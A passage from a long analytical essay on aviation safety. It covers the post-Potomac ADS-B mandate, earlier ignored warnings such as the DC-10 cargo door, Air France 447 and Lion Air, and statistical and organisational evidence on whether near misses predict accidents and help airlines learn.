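Congress has tried to impose the requirement itself. CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision* reports that a Senate bill failed in the House by one vote in February 2026, after the Pentagon withdrew its support over costs and security. NTSB (2026) said that month that it could not support the House's own bill because the bill fell short on ADS-B In and other points. The House amended the bill and passed it in April by 396 votes to 10. On 17 November, Senators Ted Cruz and Maria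 Cantwell announced that the House and Senate had agreed to require the receivers in civilian aircraft. Funk (2026) noted in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* that lawmakers had not yet settled the rules for military aircraft.

A National Academies review commissioned by Congress came out the next day. According to UA.News, it found that some of the weaknesses in the safety system remained. The FAA has removed the particular hazard that killed 67 people, but it's less clear that it would now act on the next warning from its controllers.

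### Three earlier warnings

In each of the following cases, people survived a dangerous event and others died in a similar one later. The delay ranged from almost two years to less than a day.

#### The DC-10 cargo door

On 12 June 1972 the rear cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. The hold lost pressure at once, and the air still in the cabin above pushed part of the floor down onto the control cables. The pilots managed to land at Detroit, and everyone survived. A baggage handler had forced the door's handle shut even though the latches had not fully closed.

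The people who needed to know about the danger soon learned of it. Within weeks, the NTSB recommended that the FAA require a lock that could not close unless the latches were secure, and vents to protect the floor. An engineer at Convair, which built the fuselage for McDonnell Douglas, warned in a memo that more doors were bound to open and that aircraft would probably be lost. His managers did not pass the warning on, partly because they worried about who would pay.

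The FAA could have ordered airlines to modify the door. Instead, its head informally agreed with the president of the manufacturer's Douglas division that the company would issue service bulletins asking airlines to make the changes. One change was a small support plate that made it much harder to force the handle.

On 3 March 1974, the same type of door blew off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 soon after it left Paris. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control, and all 346 people aboard died. According to the manufacturer's records, its workers had fitted the support plate to this aircraft, but they had not. Even an order from the FAA might not have prevented the crash unless someone had inspected the door itself rather than relying on the records. After the crash, the FAA made the door changes compulsory, and it later required airlines to protect the floors of large jets.

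#### Air France 447

Airliners measure their speed with pitot tubes, which face forward into the airflow. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes of an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, the pilots raised the nose until the wings stalled, and the aircraft fell into the Atlantic. All 228 people aboard died.

Pilots, the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators already knew that the pitot tubes could ice up. France's accident investigator, the BEA, found that Air France crews had reported nine temporary losses of airspeed readings on A330s and A340s between May 2008 and March 2009. Airbus had offered a newer type of tube since 2007, but left airlines to decide whether to fit it. The European regulator reviewed the events and did not order a change. In the earlier cases the readings had come back and the crews had kept control, so the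 problem looked like a nuisance that pilots could handle.

Air France decided in April 2009 to replace the tubes across these fleets. The first new ones arrived six days before the accident, too late for the aircraft that crashed. The new tubes cost very little compared with an airliner, but it was uncertain how much they would help, because their makers had designed them mainly to handle water better. Air France could also have trained its pilots to fly without reliable airspeed at high altitude, which they had practised little. Within months of the crash, the European regulator ordered airlines to replace the older tubes.

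#### The Lion Air flight of 28 October 2018

The day before the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, another Lion Air crew flew the same aircraft from Bali to Jakarta. Mechanics had just replaced the sensor that measures the angle of the wings to the airflow, and the new one read about 21 degrees too high. The error set off a stall warning at take-off, which shook the captain's control column for the rest of the flight. It also triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down and that Boeing had not described in the pilots' manual. The crew, who had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric motor that MCAS was using and carried on to Jakarta.

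The crew didn't know why the aircraft had behaved as it did, and Boeing and the FAA, who knew about MCAS, didn't know about the flight. In the maintenance log, the captain reported a warning light and disagreements in the speed and altitude readings, but left out the stall warning and the switches he had used. Engineers worked on the faults he had listed and returned the aircraft to service.

Lion Air could have grounded the aircraft until someone understood the problem, which would have meant cancelling a few flights. The next morning MCAS activated again on Flight 610, whose crew did not turn off the motor. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Indonesia's investigators concluded that Lion Air should have treated the previous flight as a serious incident.

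A national reporting system could hardly have helped in a single night, since ASRS analysts have several working days to complete their first reading of a report. For events like this, an airline needs its own rule that certain warnings automatically ground an aircraft and that the crew must describe everything they did to keep control.

Even after a fatal 737 MAX crash, Boeing and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying. They told pilots how to respond to the fault while Boeing changed the software. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

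### A near miss that led to changes

Just before midnight on 7 July 2017, the crew of Air Canada Flight 759 approached San Francisco and lined up with a taxiway beside runway 28R instead of the runway itself. Four airliners were waiting on the taxiway to take off. The runway on the other side of 28R was closed and dark, so the pilots mistook 28R for that runway and the taxiway for 28R. A pilot on the ground asked over the radio where the aircraft was going, and another crew turned on their landing lights. The Air Canada pilots abandoned the landing, but their aircraft descended to about 60 feet before it began to climb. More than 1,000 people were aboard the five aircraft.

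The NTSB investigated the event much as it would a crash, and published a full report in 2018. The FAA had already stopped clearing pilots for visual approaches to San Francisco at night when the neighbouring runway was closed, and required them to follow instrument guidance instead. The FAA also changed night staffing in the tower and began adapting ground radar at major airports to warn controllers when an aircraft was lined up with a taxiway.

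The four questions help show what was different. Everyone knew about the near miss within days, because recordings of the approach were public and nobody could describe it as routine. The FAA controlled approaches to the airport and could change the procedure on its own. The change was easy to adopt because it affected only some night landings and pilots already had the equipment. No airliner has since hit a waiting aircraft at San Francisco, though that doesn't prove the new procedure prevented a collision.

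The 2013 near miss in Washington also involved a procedure that the FAA controlled. But it led mainly to a local working group, and the remedy would have inconvenienced the Army and other helicopter operators every day. At San Francisco, by contrast, an independent agency investigated and published recommendations that the FAA had to respond to.

However, an investigation alone does not guarantee a remedy. The NTSB also investigated the Windsor flight in 1972 and recommended a better lock, but that remedy affected a manufacturer trying to sell a new aircraft. The San Francisco case had both a public investigation and a cheap remedy that one agency controlled. There are too few cases to tell how much each factor mattered.

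The recommendations that needed new equipment took longer there too. The Air Canada crew's conversation was lost because the recorder kept only the last two hours, and the aircraft flew again before anyone saved the recording. In 2018 the NTSB asked for recorders that hold 25 hours, and Congress required them in 2024.

### Signs that nobody will act

An outsider can look for four signs that an organisation would fail to act on a warning. The signs come from cases that ended badly, and some organisations probably show them for years without an accident. They are therefore better evidence of how an organisation would handle a warning than of how soon it will have a disaster.

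- Offices have no shared definition of a near miss. Ask two of them how many happened last year. If one counts 18 and another counts thousands, nobody can say whether the danger is growing or whether a remedy has worked. The offices should agree on one measure and calculate it for earlier years too.
- Nobody owns the data or has to reply to a proposal. Several groups may be able to see the data without any of them having to act. Ask who must decide what to do about a warning, by what date, and whether that person has to give a reason for refusing. The Washington controllers could not have got an answer to these questions.
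- The remedy is voluntary. A regulator may say that it has dealt with a problem because a manufacturer has issued a bulletin. Ask how many aircraft have the new part, and have someone inspect a sample, since the records for the Turkish DC-10 were wrong.
- People treat frequent events as normal. They may say that crews always cope, as they had with iced-up pitot tubes. Ask what prevented an accident each time, and what would have happened if that had failed. At Washington, the answer was often that a pilot had seen the right aircraft in the dark. Ask also how many events would make the organisation stop and reconsider. If it has never set a number, a rising count is unlikely to change anything.

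## Whether near misses predict accidents and teach airlines

If an organisation sets a number of near misses at which it will stop and reconsider, it assumes that more near misses mean a greater risk of an accident. For airlines, the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Near misses can still be worth studying even if their number doesn't predict accidents, because a single one can reveal a fixable fault. Studies of whether airlines become safer after near misses have had mixed results.

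### What 200 near misses a year can show

Suppose an airline has 200 near misses a year, and such events have a 1 in 2,000 chance of ending in an accident. Both numbers are invented. The airline would average 200 ÷ 2,000 = 0.1 accidents a year, or one every ten years.

An airline that averages one fatal accident a decade could easily go five years without one. If accidents happen independently of each other, the chance of having none is e^(−m), where m is the expected number. Over five years m is 0.5, so the chance is 61%. Arnold Barnett, a professor of management science at MIT, and Alexander Wang calculate the chances over ten years in Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). The same airline has about a 37% chance of no fatal accidents in that time, a 37% chance of one and a 26% chance of more.

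Five years without an accident therefore prove little. The table shows what five years would look like if the airline still had 200 near misses a year but the danger of each one were higher or lower.

| Chance that an event ends in an accident | Accidents to expect | Chance of none in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | One every 2.5 years | 14% |
| 1 in 2,000 | One every 10 years | 61% |
| 1 in 20,000 | One every 100 years | 95% |

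The airline would need about 30 years without an accident before it could reject the 1 in 2,000 figure at the usual 5% level. By then it would have replaced most of its aircraft and procedures.

Near misses provide an answer much sooner. The airline has about 1,000 of them in five years, and a count that size typically varies by chance by about its square root, 32, or 3%. If it has 1,200 in the next five years, the increase is far too large to be luck. This comparison assumes that the airline records a steady share of its near misses, which voluntary reporting doesn't ensure.

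The airline now knows its rate of near misses to within about 3%. To estimate its accident rate, it multiplies that rate by the assumed chance that a near miss becomes an accident, 1 in 2,000. If the true chance is 1 in 500, the estimate is four times too low, however carefully the airline counted near misses.

An airline's own records can't settle how likely a dangerous event is to end in an accident. Suppose an airline has had 2,000 dangerous events, and one ended in an accident. The obvious estimate is 1 in 2,000, but with only one accident the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 79,000 to 1 in 360.

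The average also hides how much risk varies between near misses. Of the 200, perhaps 180 are mild and together contribute 0.01 accidents a year, while the other 20 contribute 0.09. If the airline eliminates 100 of the mild ones, its managers can truthfully report half as many near misses, but the risk of an accident will have fallen by only about 6%.

Analysts can narrow the gap by studying the steps between an error and a collision. *Application of Bayesian Networks and Information Theory* uses reports of simple operational errors to predict serious losses of separation, which are much more common than collisions. But analysts still have to estimate how often a serious loss of separation ends in a collision, and they have few collisions to base that estimate on.

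### Heinrich's ratio

The best-known general ratio of near misses to injuries came from H. W. Heinrich, who wrote about factory safety in the 1930s. He proposed that there are 29 minor injuries and 300 near misses for every major injury, according to *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive-care units in India. People came to call this ratio a law, although it was only an estimate. More than 30 years later, Frank Bird tested it on records of more than 1.7 million accidents.

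A sample that large can give a precise average for the workplaces in it, but that average may not apply to airlines, or to each kind of danger at one airline. The ratio also depends on what counts as a near miss. The Washington records could give a ratio of 15,214 encounters to one collision, or 85 to one if only the closest encounters count.

Safety managers often combine the ratio with the claim that minor and major events have the same causes. Heinrich attributed 88% of near misses and workplace injuries to unsafe acts. If the causes are the same and the ratio is fixed, an airline that halves its minor events should also halve its accidents.

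The claim about causes is plausible for events of the same kind. Anything that prevented the United crew's mistake at Dulles would probably have prevented the TWA crew's too. The claim is much less plausible for all incidents together. For example, preventing cabin crew from falling in turbulence protects them from injury but doesn't make the aircraft less likely to hit a mountain.

### Do airlines with more incidents kill more passengers?

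Barnett and Wang tested whether the overall count of non-fatal events works as a measure of safety. For US airlines with annual revenue above $1 billion, they compared each airline's rate of these events with its passengers' risk of death from January 1990 to March 1996.

They measured that risk as the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it. To calculate it, they added up the share of passengers killed in each fatal accident and divided the total by the number of flights. An accident that killed a fifth of the passengers, for example, counted as 0.2. This gives a crash that kills one passenger in 300 less weight than one that kills all of them.

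Airlines with more incidents tended to have a slightly lower risk of deaths, although the risk should have been higher if incidents predicted deaths. The correlation with risk was −0.10 for incidents alone, −0.21 for incidents and accidents together, −0.29 for accidents alone and −0.34 for serious accidents, which exclude turbulence injuries and mishaps at the gate. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rates rise together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated. Barnett (1997) remarked in *Up Where We Belong*, a set of symposium slides, that the indicator gets worse when minor events are removed, although one would expect it to get better.

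The industry's overall history also contradicts a fixed ratio. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per 100,000 US domestic flights doubled, while passengers' risk of death fell by two-thirds.

These correlations don't show that incidents make an airline safer. The article gives neither the number of airlines nor a significance test, but with a dozen airlines, a correlation would have to be above about 0.58 or below about -0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, and all of these are much closer to zero.

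The differences in death risk between these airlines may also have been mostly luck, in which case no indicator could have correlated strongly with them. The seven long-established national airlines and their defunct competitors had 15 fatal accidents from 1987 to 1996, and USAir's risk was five times that of the others. If all the airlines had been equally safe, there would still have been about an 11% chance of one having as large a share of the losses as USAir did. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the others'.

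Three other explanations may account for the negative sign, if it needs explaining:

- Some airlines report more. A careful airline may record more incidents than a careless one. This could also explain some of the doubling up to the mid-1980s, since the FAA introduced a computerised surveillance system in 1984 that greatly increased the number of incidents on record. It doesn't work well for serious accidents, which are hard to hide.
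- Airlines learn. Those that have many frightening events may become more careful.
- The fatal accidents are missing from the other count. Suppose two airlines each have ten serious accidents, and by luck one of the first airline's kills passengers and three of the second's do. The first has nine non-fatal accidents and the second has seven, so the airline with more deaths has fewer non-fatal accidents. The effect would be strongest for serious accidents, because fatal ones make up a larger share of them, and that is the pattern in the correlations.

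The last explanation seems the most likely, though nobody has published the test that would confirm it.

A comparison between very different groups of airlines suggests the opposite. Haunschild and Sullivan's *Learning from Complexity* (2002) reports 1.18 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures at the largest US commercial airlines between 1983 and 1997, and 8.78 at medium-sized regional ones. Barnett and Wang estimated the risk of death on American commuter flights in propeller aircraft at 1 in 2 million, more than three times the risk on domestic jets. The two groups of small airlines aren't identical, and commuter aircraft use more difficult airports, but the groups with more incidents also had more deaths. Incident counts may therefore identify a group of airlines that is several times more dangerous, but they can't rank a dozen large airlines that all have good records.

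Barnett and Wang thought safety professionals must learn what they can from every non-fatal event. They objected only to using the number of these events to measure how safe an airline currently is.

### Do airlines improve after a near miss?

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, looked for signs of this learning at 64 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. They used a type of regression suited to counts of rare events. They compared each airline with its own record in other years, so lasting differences between airlines, such as mountainous routes, could not produce the result. Barnett and Wang compared airlines with each other, so the two studies don't contradict one another.

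Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that carried no clear warning of serious danger.

Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* gives two conditions under which airlines learned. The near miss had to fall into a category that people recognised, and they had to know that events in that category had caused accidents before. A fire on board and ice on the wings meet both conditions, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016), but an aircraft that rolls on the runway when it should be stationary doesn't. The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline 'near misses' could improve safety* adds others that airlines tended to overlook:

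- a crew member who becomes unable to work
- faults in cockpit displays
- poor handling while the aircraft slows down after landing
- congestion on taxiways
- false alarms

The results fit the response to iced-up pitot tubes and to the alerts at Washington, which had both come to seem routine. If airlines improve mainly after near misses that resemble past accidents, they learn least from near misses involving dangers that haven't killed anyone yet, where an early warning would be most useful.

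Airlines may fail to improve after a taxiway jam because taxiway jams rarely have much to do with accidents, in which case they are right to focus on fires. A lack of improvement could therefore mean either that airlines neglected a warning or that there was little to learn. Madsen and his colleagues also used "near miss" broadly. Madsen cited research that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights, and no airline could investigate all of those as warnings of a crash.

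Airlines might also improve after an accident without learning anything, because a better year will probably follow an unusually bad one. This can't explain why they improved after accidents at other companies, but new FAA rules might, since they often follow an accident and apply to every airline. The "learning" measured in such a study may therefore include changes that a regulator imposed.

Madsen said that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry in the world, but that they might be overlooking the ones that seem harmless.

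### Which events teach most

Haunschild and Sullivan studied whether airlines learn more when their mishaps have varied causes. They examined 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 airlines, and two coders sorted the causes of each into 23 categories, such as pilot error or maintenance error.

They measured the variety of causes as −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of causes in each category. An event with a single cause scores 0. An event with two mechanical causes and one pilot error scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical cause, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10. They applied the formula to each event separately and to all of an airline's events together. They gave recent events more weight than those from two or three years earlier.

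Airlines with more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents and incidents:

- When individual events had more varied causes, by one standard deviation, the later rate was lower by about 0.88 per 100,000 departures.
- When an airline's events as a whole had more varied causes, by the same measure, it was lower by about 1.66.

The average was 4.07, so these are large differences. The calculation allowed for the airline's size, age and number of earlier events.

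One airline executive described how varied accidents can help an airline learn. His airline had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without having the aircraft de-iced. In the other, mechanics who had been checking a warning light forgot to put covers back on the engines, and both engines lost oil in flight. If the airline had looked at either accident alone, it could have blamed the pilot or the mechanics. Because the two had so little in common, its managers looked further and found that both the pilot and the mechanics had been rushing to get their flights out on time.

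Airlines learned much less from repetition. Many errors of one type did not lead to fewer errors of that type later, except among events with a single cause. This suggests that repeated warnings of the same kind will not necessarily force a change. The controllers at Washington, for example, had seen much the same conflict for more than a decade.

Variety mainly benefited airlines that flew few types of aircraft. The biggest airlines, which had mixed fleets, seemed to learn from the whole industry's experience. They have staff who study other companies' accidents, and the FAA probably watches them more closely. A small operator may therefore learn more from thoroughly investigating its own varied mishaps than a large one would, since the large one may already be getting similar lessons from elsewhere.

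The evidence is weaker for near misses in particular. When Haunschild and Sullivan analysed incidents separately, greater variety across an airline's incidents was associated with fewer later incidents, but the result was only just significant at the 5% level. They describe the effect of variety within single incidents as marginally significant, although the estimate in their table is much smaller than its margin of error.

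These separate models also compare incidents with later incidents, and accidents with later accidents, so they don't test whether learning from incidents prevents accidents. The two coauthors counted fatal and non-fatal accidents together, partly because fatal ones were too rare to analyse and partly because earlier research suggested that the same factors affect both. Barnett and Wang's figures give some reason to doubt that the same factors do. An airline that learns to have fewer minor mishaps has probably also reduced its risk of a crash, but this study can't show by how much.

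The reports may limit what airlines can learn. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports from European airline pilots and found that learning opportunities were scarcest for incidents caused by a pilot's poor decision, and that confidential reporting helped. Pilots may be more willing to describe a slip of the hand than a choice that looks foolish afterwards. Haunschild and Sullivan cite research in which private pilots learned more from experience than airline pilots did. The researchers' explanation was that airline pilots have to answer to supervisors.

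### Danger or skill?

A near miss is evidence both that something dangerous happened and that the crew or the system coped. March, Sproull and Tamuz made this point in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), using the example of a pilot who narrowly avoids a collision. The airline can conclude that it nearly lost an aircraft or that its pilots are good at avoiding collisions, and both conclusions are partly true.

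Georgetown University gives an example from four airports with equipment that tracks aircraft on the ground. In one month, no aircraft collided with each other on a taxiway, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision.

| Airport | Within three seconds of a collision | Interactions between aircraft | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Kennedy | 8 | 148,883 | 1 in 18,600 |
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 1 in 12,100 |
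| Minneapolis-St Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 1 in 10,800 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 1 in 3,300 |

Madsen and his colleagues asked whether Atlanta was more dangerous than Minneapolis or simply better at handling aircraft close together. They reported a 31% higher rate for Atlanta, but the figures give a rate per interaction about 11% lower, so they presumably divided by something else, such as flights. The figures don't show whether Atlanta's controllers were skilled or lucky, and Minneapolis had only six events, too few to tell which airport had the higher rate.

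People tend to interpret near misses in the more reassuring way. Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin studied this in three settings: household hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes their summary. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened did more to protect themselves. The pattern held among people with different levels of real expertise.

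None of the three settings was an airline, so the results don't show how a trained safety investigator would respond, but they do suggest that the wording of a report matters. Someone reporting United's flight in October 1974 could have written "The crew corrected the descent and landed normally" or "the aircraft was 25 miles from the airport at an altitude that would have hit the mountain on a slightly different track." The second would probably have worried more people.

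Taking comfort from a near miss is sometimes rational. Suppose a manager thinks a type of event is equally likely to have an accident rate of 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. After 20 such events end safely, she can reasonably lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 11%. If the two possible rates were 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000, the same 20 safe outcomes should lower it only to 49.8%. Airline accidents are rare enough that she nearly always faces the second case, so she learns almost nothing about the accident rate from safe endings, however reassuring they feel. She can still learn from the number of near misses how often her aircraft are exposed to the danger.

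Southwest Airlines pilots had repeatedly and successfully used a steep, fast approach known as a "slam dunk". On 5 March 2000 the crew of Flight 1455 tried it at Burbank, California, where the runway is fairly short for a Boeing 737. The aircraft went through a metal fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Investigators concluded that the accident would probably not have happened on a longer runway. The earlier landings had shown that a long runway could make up for the mistake, but crews apparently took them as proof that the approach was safe.

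### How investigators use a small event

Airline safety staff can investigate near misses instead of relying on counts or on how an event felt. Carl Macrae studied this work at five large airlines and two air safety agencies in Britain and Australia for his book *Close Calls* (2014). Downer (2017), in *Book Review*, describes the book as a close account of how investigators find risks in events that ended without a catastrophe, when the signals are weak and people disagree about the causes.

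Some near misses need little interpretation. In 1989 a Boeing 747 crew misjudged a landing in fog near Heathrow and cleared a hotel by a few feet, and guests ran screaming into the street. Other near misses leave almost nothing to notice, so a controller who nearly confuses two flights' call signs may come close to causing a collision without realising it. Macrae's investigators had rules of thumb for interpreting brief departures from normal, and reporting rules that encouraged people to mention them.

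This kind of judgement can make up for some of the weaknesses of counting. An investigator who knows how few things could still have alerted Air Canada's crew at San Francisco doesn't need 1,000 similar events to see that the flight came close to an accident. Asking what prevented an accident can also reveal danger in kinds of events that have never caused one. Madsen and his colleagues found that airlines did not improve after events of this kind.

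Macrae's fieldwork is better evidence of how experts reach their conclusions than of how often they are right. It doesn't compare accident rates between airlines whose investigators worked well and those whose investigators worked badly. Barnett and Wang's figures suggest that such a comparison could take decades, because large airlines have so few fatal accidents.

Serious near misses may also become too rare to learn enough from. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) argues that the better airlines get at reducing accidents and serious incidents, the less they will have to learn from if they study only those. It recommends that they also examine ordinary flights, and learn from how people work as well as from outcomes. A crew that uses a slam-dunk approach on a long runway and stops comfortably gives the airline much the same warning about its approaches as the crew at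 Burbank did, and the airline can act on it without calling the flight a near miss.

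## How much of the safety gain came from events that killed no one

Flying has become much safer in the half-century since the United States began to collect reports of near misses, and people who want other industries to do the same often assume that these reports are a large part of the reason. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), which introduced a public database of AI failures, says that commercial aviation owes much of its growing safety to the analysis of past accidents and incidents, and cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. The paper didn't test what caused the fall, and it credits the analysis of accidents and incidents together, so it doesn't show how much to expect from near misses alone.

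### The fall in risk since 1968

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra published a long series of worldwide death risks in 2024. MIT News' *Study* gives their figures, which include deaths in deliberate attacks on aviation. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these figures, with the yearly fall measured between the midpoints of neighbouring periods.

| Period | Passenger boardings per death | Times safer than the period before | Average fall in risk per year |
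|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 | – | – |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 | 2.1 | 7% |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million | 1.7 | 5% |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 | 7% |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million | 2.9 | 10% |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million | 1.7 | 7% |

Passengers were about 39 times safer at the end of the series than at the start. McGregor's 81-fold figure is larger partly because it counts deaths per mile. *Airline Safety*, a study of the years 1977 to 1986, found that the risk of a nonstop flight doesn't depend on its length, so deaths per mile fall when people take longer flights, even if no flight has become safer. For the United States alone, the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022) cites industry statistics showing a more than 40-fold improvement over several decades.

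Newer official figures suggest that the improvement has continued, though unevenly. Airlines carried nearly 5 billion passengers in 2025, according to ICAO's *International Civil Aviation Organization analysis reveals major priorities for air transport safety* (2026). ICAO counted 387 deaths that year, according to The Bangladesh Monitor's *Fewer air accidents in 2025, fatalities rise on catastrophic crashes*. That is about one death per 13 million passengers, much the same as in 2018–22. But ICAO (2025) put deaths in 2023 and 2024 at only 72 and 296. Assuming 5 billion passengers in each of the three years, the combined risk would be one death per 20 million passengers. Airlines carried fewer in 2023 and 2024, so the true risk was somewhat higher, but almost certainly lower than in 2018–22.

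These comparisons are rough, because the organisations count different flights and different deaths. ICAO's total for 2025 appears to include people on the ground. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 394 deaths on board, and Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026), which includes some smaller aircraft, counted 420. One crash can also account for most of a year's deaths. IATA's measure of passengers' risk nearly tripled between 2024 and 2025, although fatal accidents rose only from seven to eight. Barnett therefore prefers to look at whole decades, and gives the example of 12 deaths in 2017 and 473 in 2018 (MIT News).

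### Whether the fall sped up

If most of the safety gain had come from learning from near misses, one might expect risk to have fallen faster after ASRS opened in 1976. The worldwide series can't show whether it did, because it has only one period before then. *Airline Safety* goes back further for the large, long-established US airlines. Their death risk per flight fell about 2.5-fold between the early 1960s and the early 1970s, without ASRS, and then fourfold over a similar length of time, to about one in 11 million in 1977–86.

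The later fall was steeper, but luck could account for the difference. Suppose, for illustration, that these airlines made 50 million flights in each period. A risk of one in 11 million would then mean the deaths of about 4.5 full planeloads of people, and the earlier risk about 18. If we treat each planeload as one crash, the true improvement could plausibly be from 1.4-fold to 11-fold. The fourfold figure also leaves out the new airlines that began flying jets after deregulation. Their passengers faced twelve times the risk, which cut recent progress in domestic jet safety by nearly half.

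Comparing countries is more informative. In the same study, international airlines from communist and developing countries had about eight times the death risk of those from industrialised countries. That ratio had hardly changed in 25 years, so risk must have fallen by a similar proportion in both groups. Few airlines in the more dangerous group can have had anything like ASRS, but they bought many of the same kinds of aircraft and equipment. They could also have benefited from American near misses through better manuals and designs, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect from ASRS.

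The timing looks better for flight-data monitoring. The largest improvement in Barnett and Reig Torra's series came between 1998–2007 and 2008–17, when many more airlines were analysing their recordings. The change in the United States was even larger. According to Aviation Week's *Improved U.S. Air Safety Makes Latest FAA Review More Challenging*, nine US airline accidents killed 508 people in the decade up to 2009. The last was the crash of a Colgan Air flight near Buffalo in February 2009. Between then and the collision over the Potomac in January 2025, only two passengers died in US airline accidents, each in a separate accident.

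US airlines became much safer after 2009, and luck can't explain the change. At the earlier rate of 0.9 fatal accidents a year, we would expect about 14 in those 16 years, and the chance of two or fewer is below 1 in 10,000. Choosing a period that starts just after one crash and ends just before another exaggerates the improvement, but not by nearly enough to change the conclusion.

It is harder to say what made them safer, because several changes would have reduced accidents at about the same time. ASIAS, the pool of airline reports and flight data, grew quickly over those years. The Colgan crash led Congress and the FAA to change the rules on pilots' training, experience and rest. Airlines also kept replacing old aircraft, and the whole fleet by then had the terrain warnings ordered in 2000.

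A steady rate of improvement wouldn't prove that near misses contributed nothing, either. Regulators and manufacturers tend to deal with the largest and most obvious dangers first, so progress should slow unless someone finds new ways to improve safety. Barnett said it is hard to keep improving at the same rate after decades of sharp gains. Near misses may have kept the rate steady when it would otherwise have slowed. He and Reig Torra measured the trend without trying to explain it, though he suggested that technology, training and the work of the FAA and NTSB had all contributed.

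### Ten measures and what prompted them

Looking at individual safety measures avoids some of these problems, but it needs a rule for assigning credit. The table below separates two kinds:

- The trigger is the event that made a regulator, Congress or the industry adopt the measure when it did. A "crash" here means an accident that killed someone. If a measure had been under development for years and a crash led to its adoption, the crash is still the trigger.
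- The evidence is whatever people used to understand the danger and design the measure. It can come from several sources.

| Measure | Trigger | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-proximity warning, ordered by 1975 | Crash: Flight 514 near Dulles (1974), after others into high ground | Accident reports and engineering tests |
| Crew training in communication and teamwork, from about 1980 | Crash: a United DC-8 that ran out of fuel at Portland, Oregon (1978) | Accident reports, simulator research and ASRS reports |
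| Sterile-cockpit rule, 1981 | Crash: an Eastern Air Lines DC-9 at Charlotte (1974) | The accident report and ASRS reports |
| Fire-resistant seats, floor lighting and smoke detectors, from 1984 | Crash: a fire on an Air Canada DC-9 at Cincinnati (1983) | Accident reports and FAA fire tests |
| Wind-shear warning, ordered in 1988 | Crash: a Delta jet at Dallas–Fort Worth (1985) | Flight recordings from crashes and weather research |
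| Collision avoidance, ordered in 1989 | Crash: a collision over Cerritos, California (1986) | Engineering research since the 1950s; ASRS claims a part |
| Terrain warning that looks ahead, ordered in 2000 | Crash: an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia (1995) | Accident reports and digital terrain maps |
| New rudder controls for the Boeing 737, ordered in 2002 | Crashes: Colorado Springs (1991) and near Pittsburgh (1994) | Wreckage, recordings and a flight that landed safely |
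| Corrected minimum altitudes for controllers, from 2009 | Non-fatal events: unnecessary terrain warnings | Pilots' reports, flight data and radar |
| More reliable engines, a gradual improvement | Research and new technology | Tests and failures in service, most of which killed no one |

Crashes triggered eight of the ten measures, but events that killed no one supplied some of the evidence for at least five: crew training, the sterile-cockpit rule, and the measures concerning the rudder, the controllers' altitudes and the engines.

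A near miss helped investigators explain a rudder fault in the 737, but the pressure to find an explanation came from two fatal crashes. Both aircraft had rolled over and dived into the ground, killing everyone aboard, and investigators could not establish why the first had done so. In June 1996, an Eastwind Airlines 737 began to roll on its way into Richmond, Virginia, and the captain managed to land. Investigators could now interview a crew who had felt the fault and test an intact aircraft. This evidence helped them conclude that the rudder could jam and move the opposite way to the pilot's command.

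Engines improved in much the same way without confidential reporting. When an engine fails in flight, the crew usually has at least one other that works, so manufacturers have been able to study far more failures than crashes. Airlines also have no reason to hide a broken turbine blade from the company that has to replace it. Mechanical faults may be the easiest kind of non-fatal event to learn from, because they leave a broken part that someone can examine.

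A different set of ten measures would change the tally, and a list of major measures probably favours those that followed crashes. Regulators usually explain a federal rule publicly and name the disaster behind it. A corrected chart or repainted taxiway leaves much less of a record, and nobody would include it on such a list even if it had prevented a collision.

The rule for assigning triggers also favours crashes. Flight 514 is listed as the trigger for ground-proximity warning, although United's crew had faced the same danger six weeks earlier. If the FAA had acted on the United flight, the trigger would have been a near miss. A long list of crashes in that column may therefore reflect how often people ignored earlier warnings, as well as how much they learned from the crashes.

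### What ASRS claims to have done

CALLBACK's anniversary issue of April 2026 says ASRS contributed to three of the ten measures. It describes ASRS as key to the evolution of crew training around 1979, says the sterile-cockpit rule had "considerable ASRS input", and traces the beginnings of collision avoidance to ASRS. It does not give enough detail to check how large any of these contributions was.

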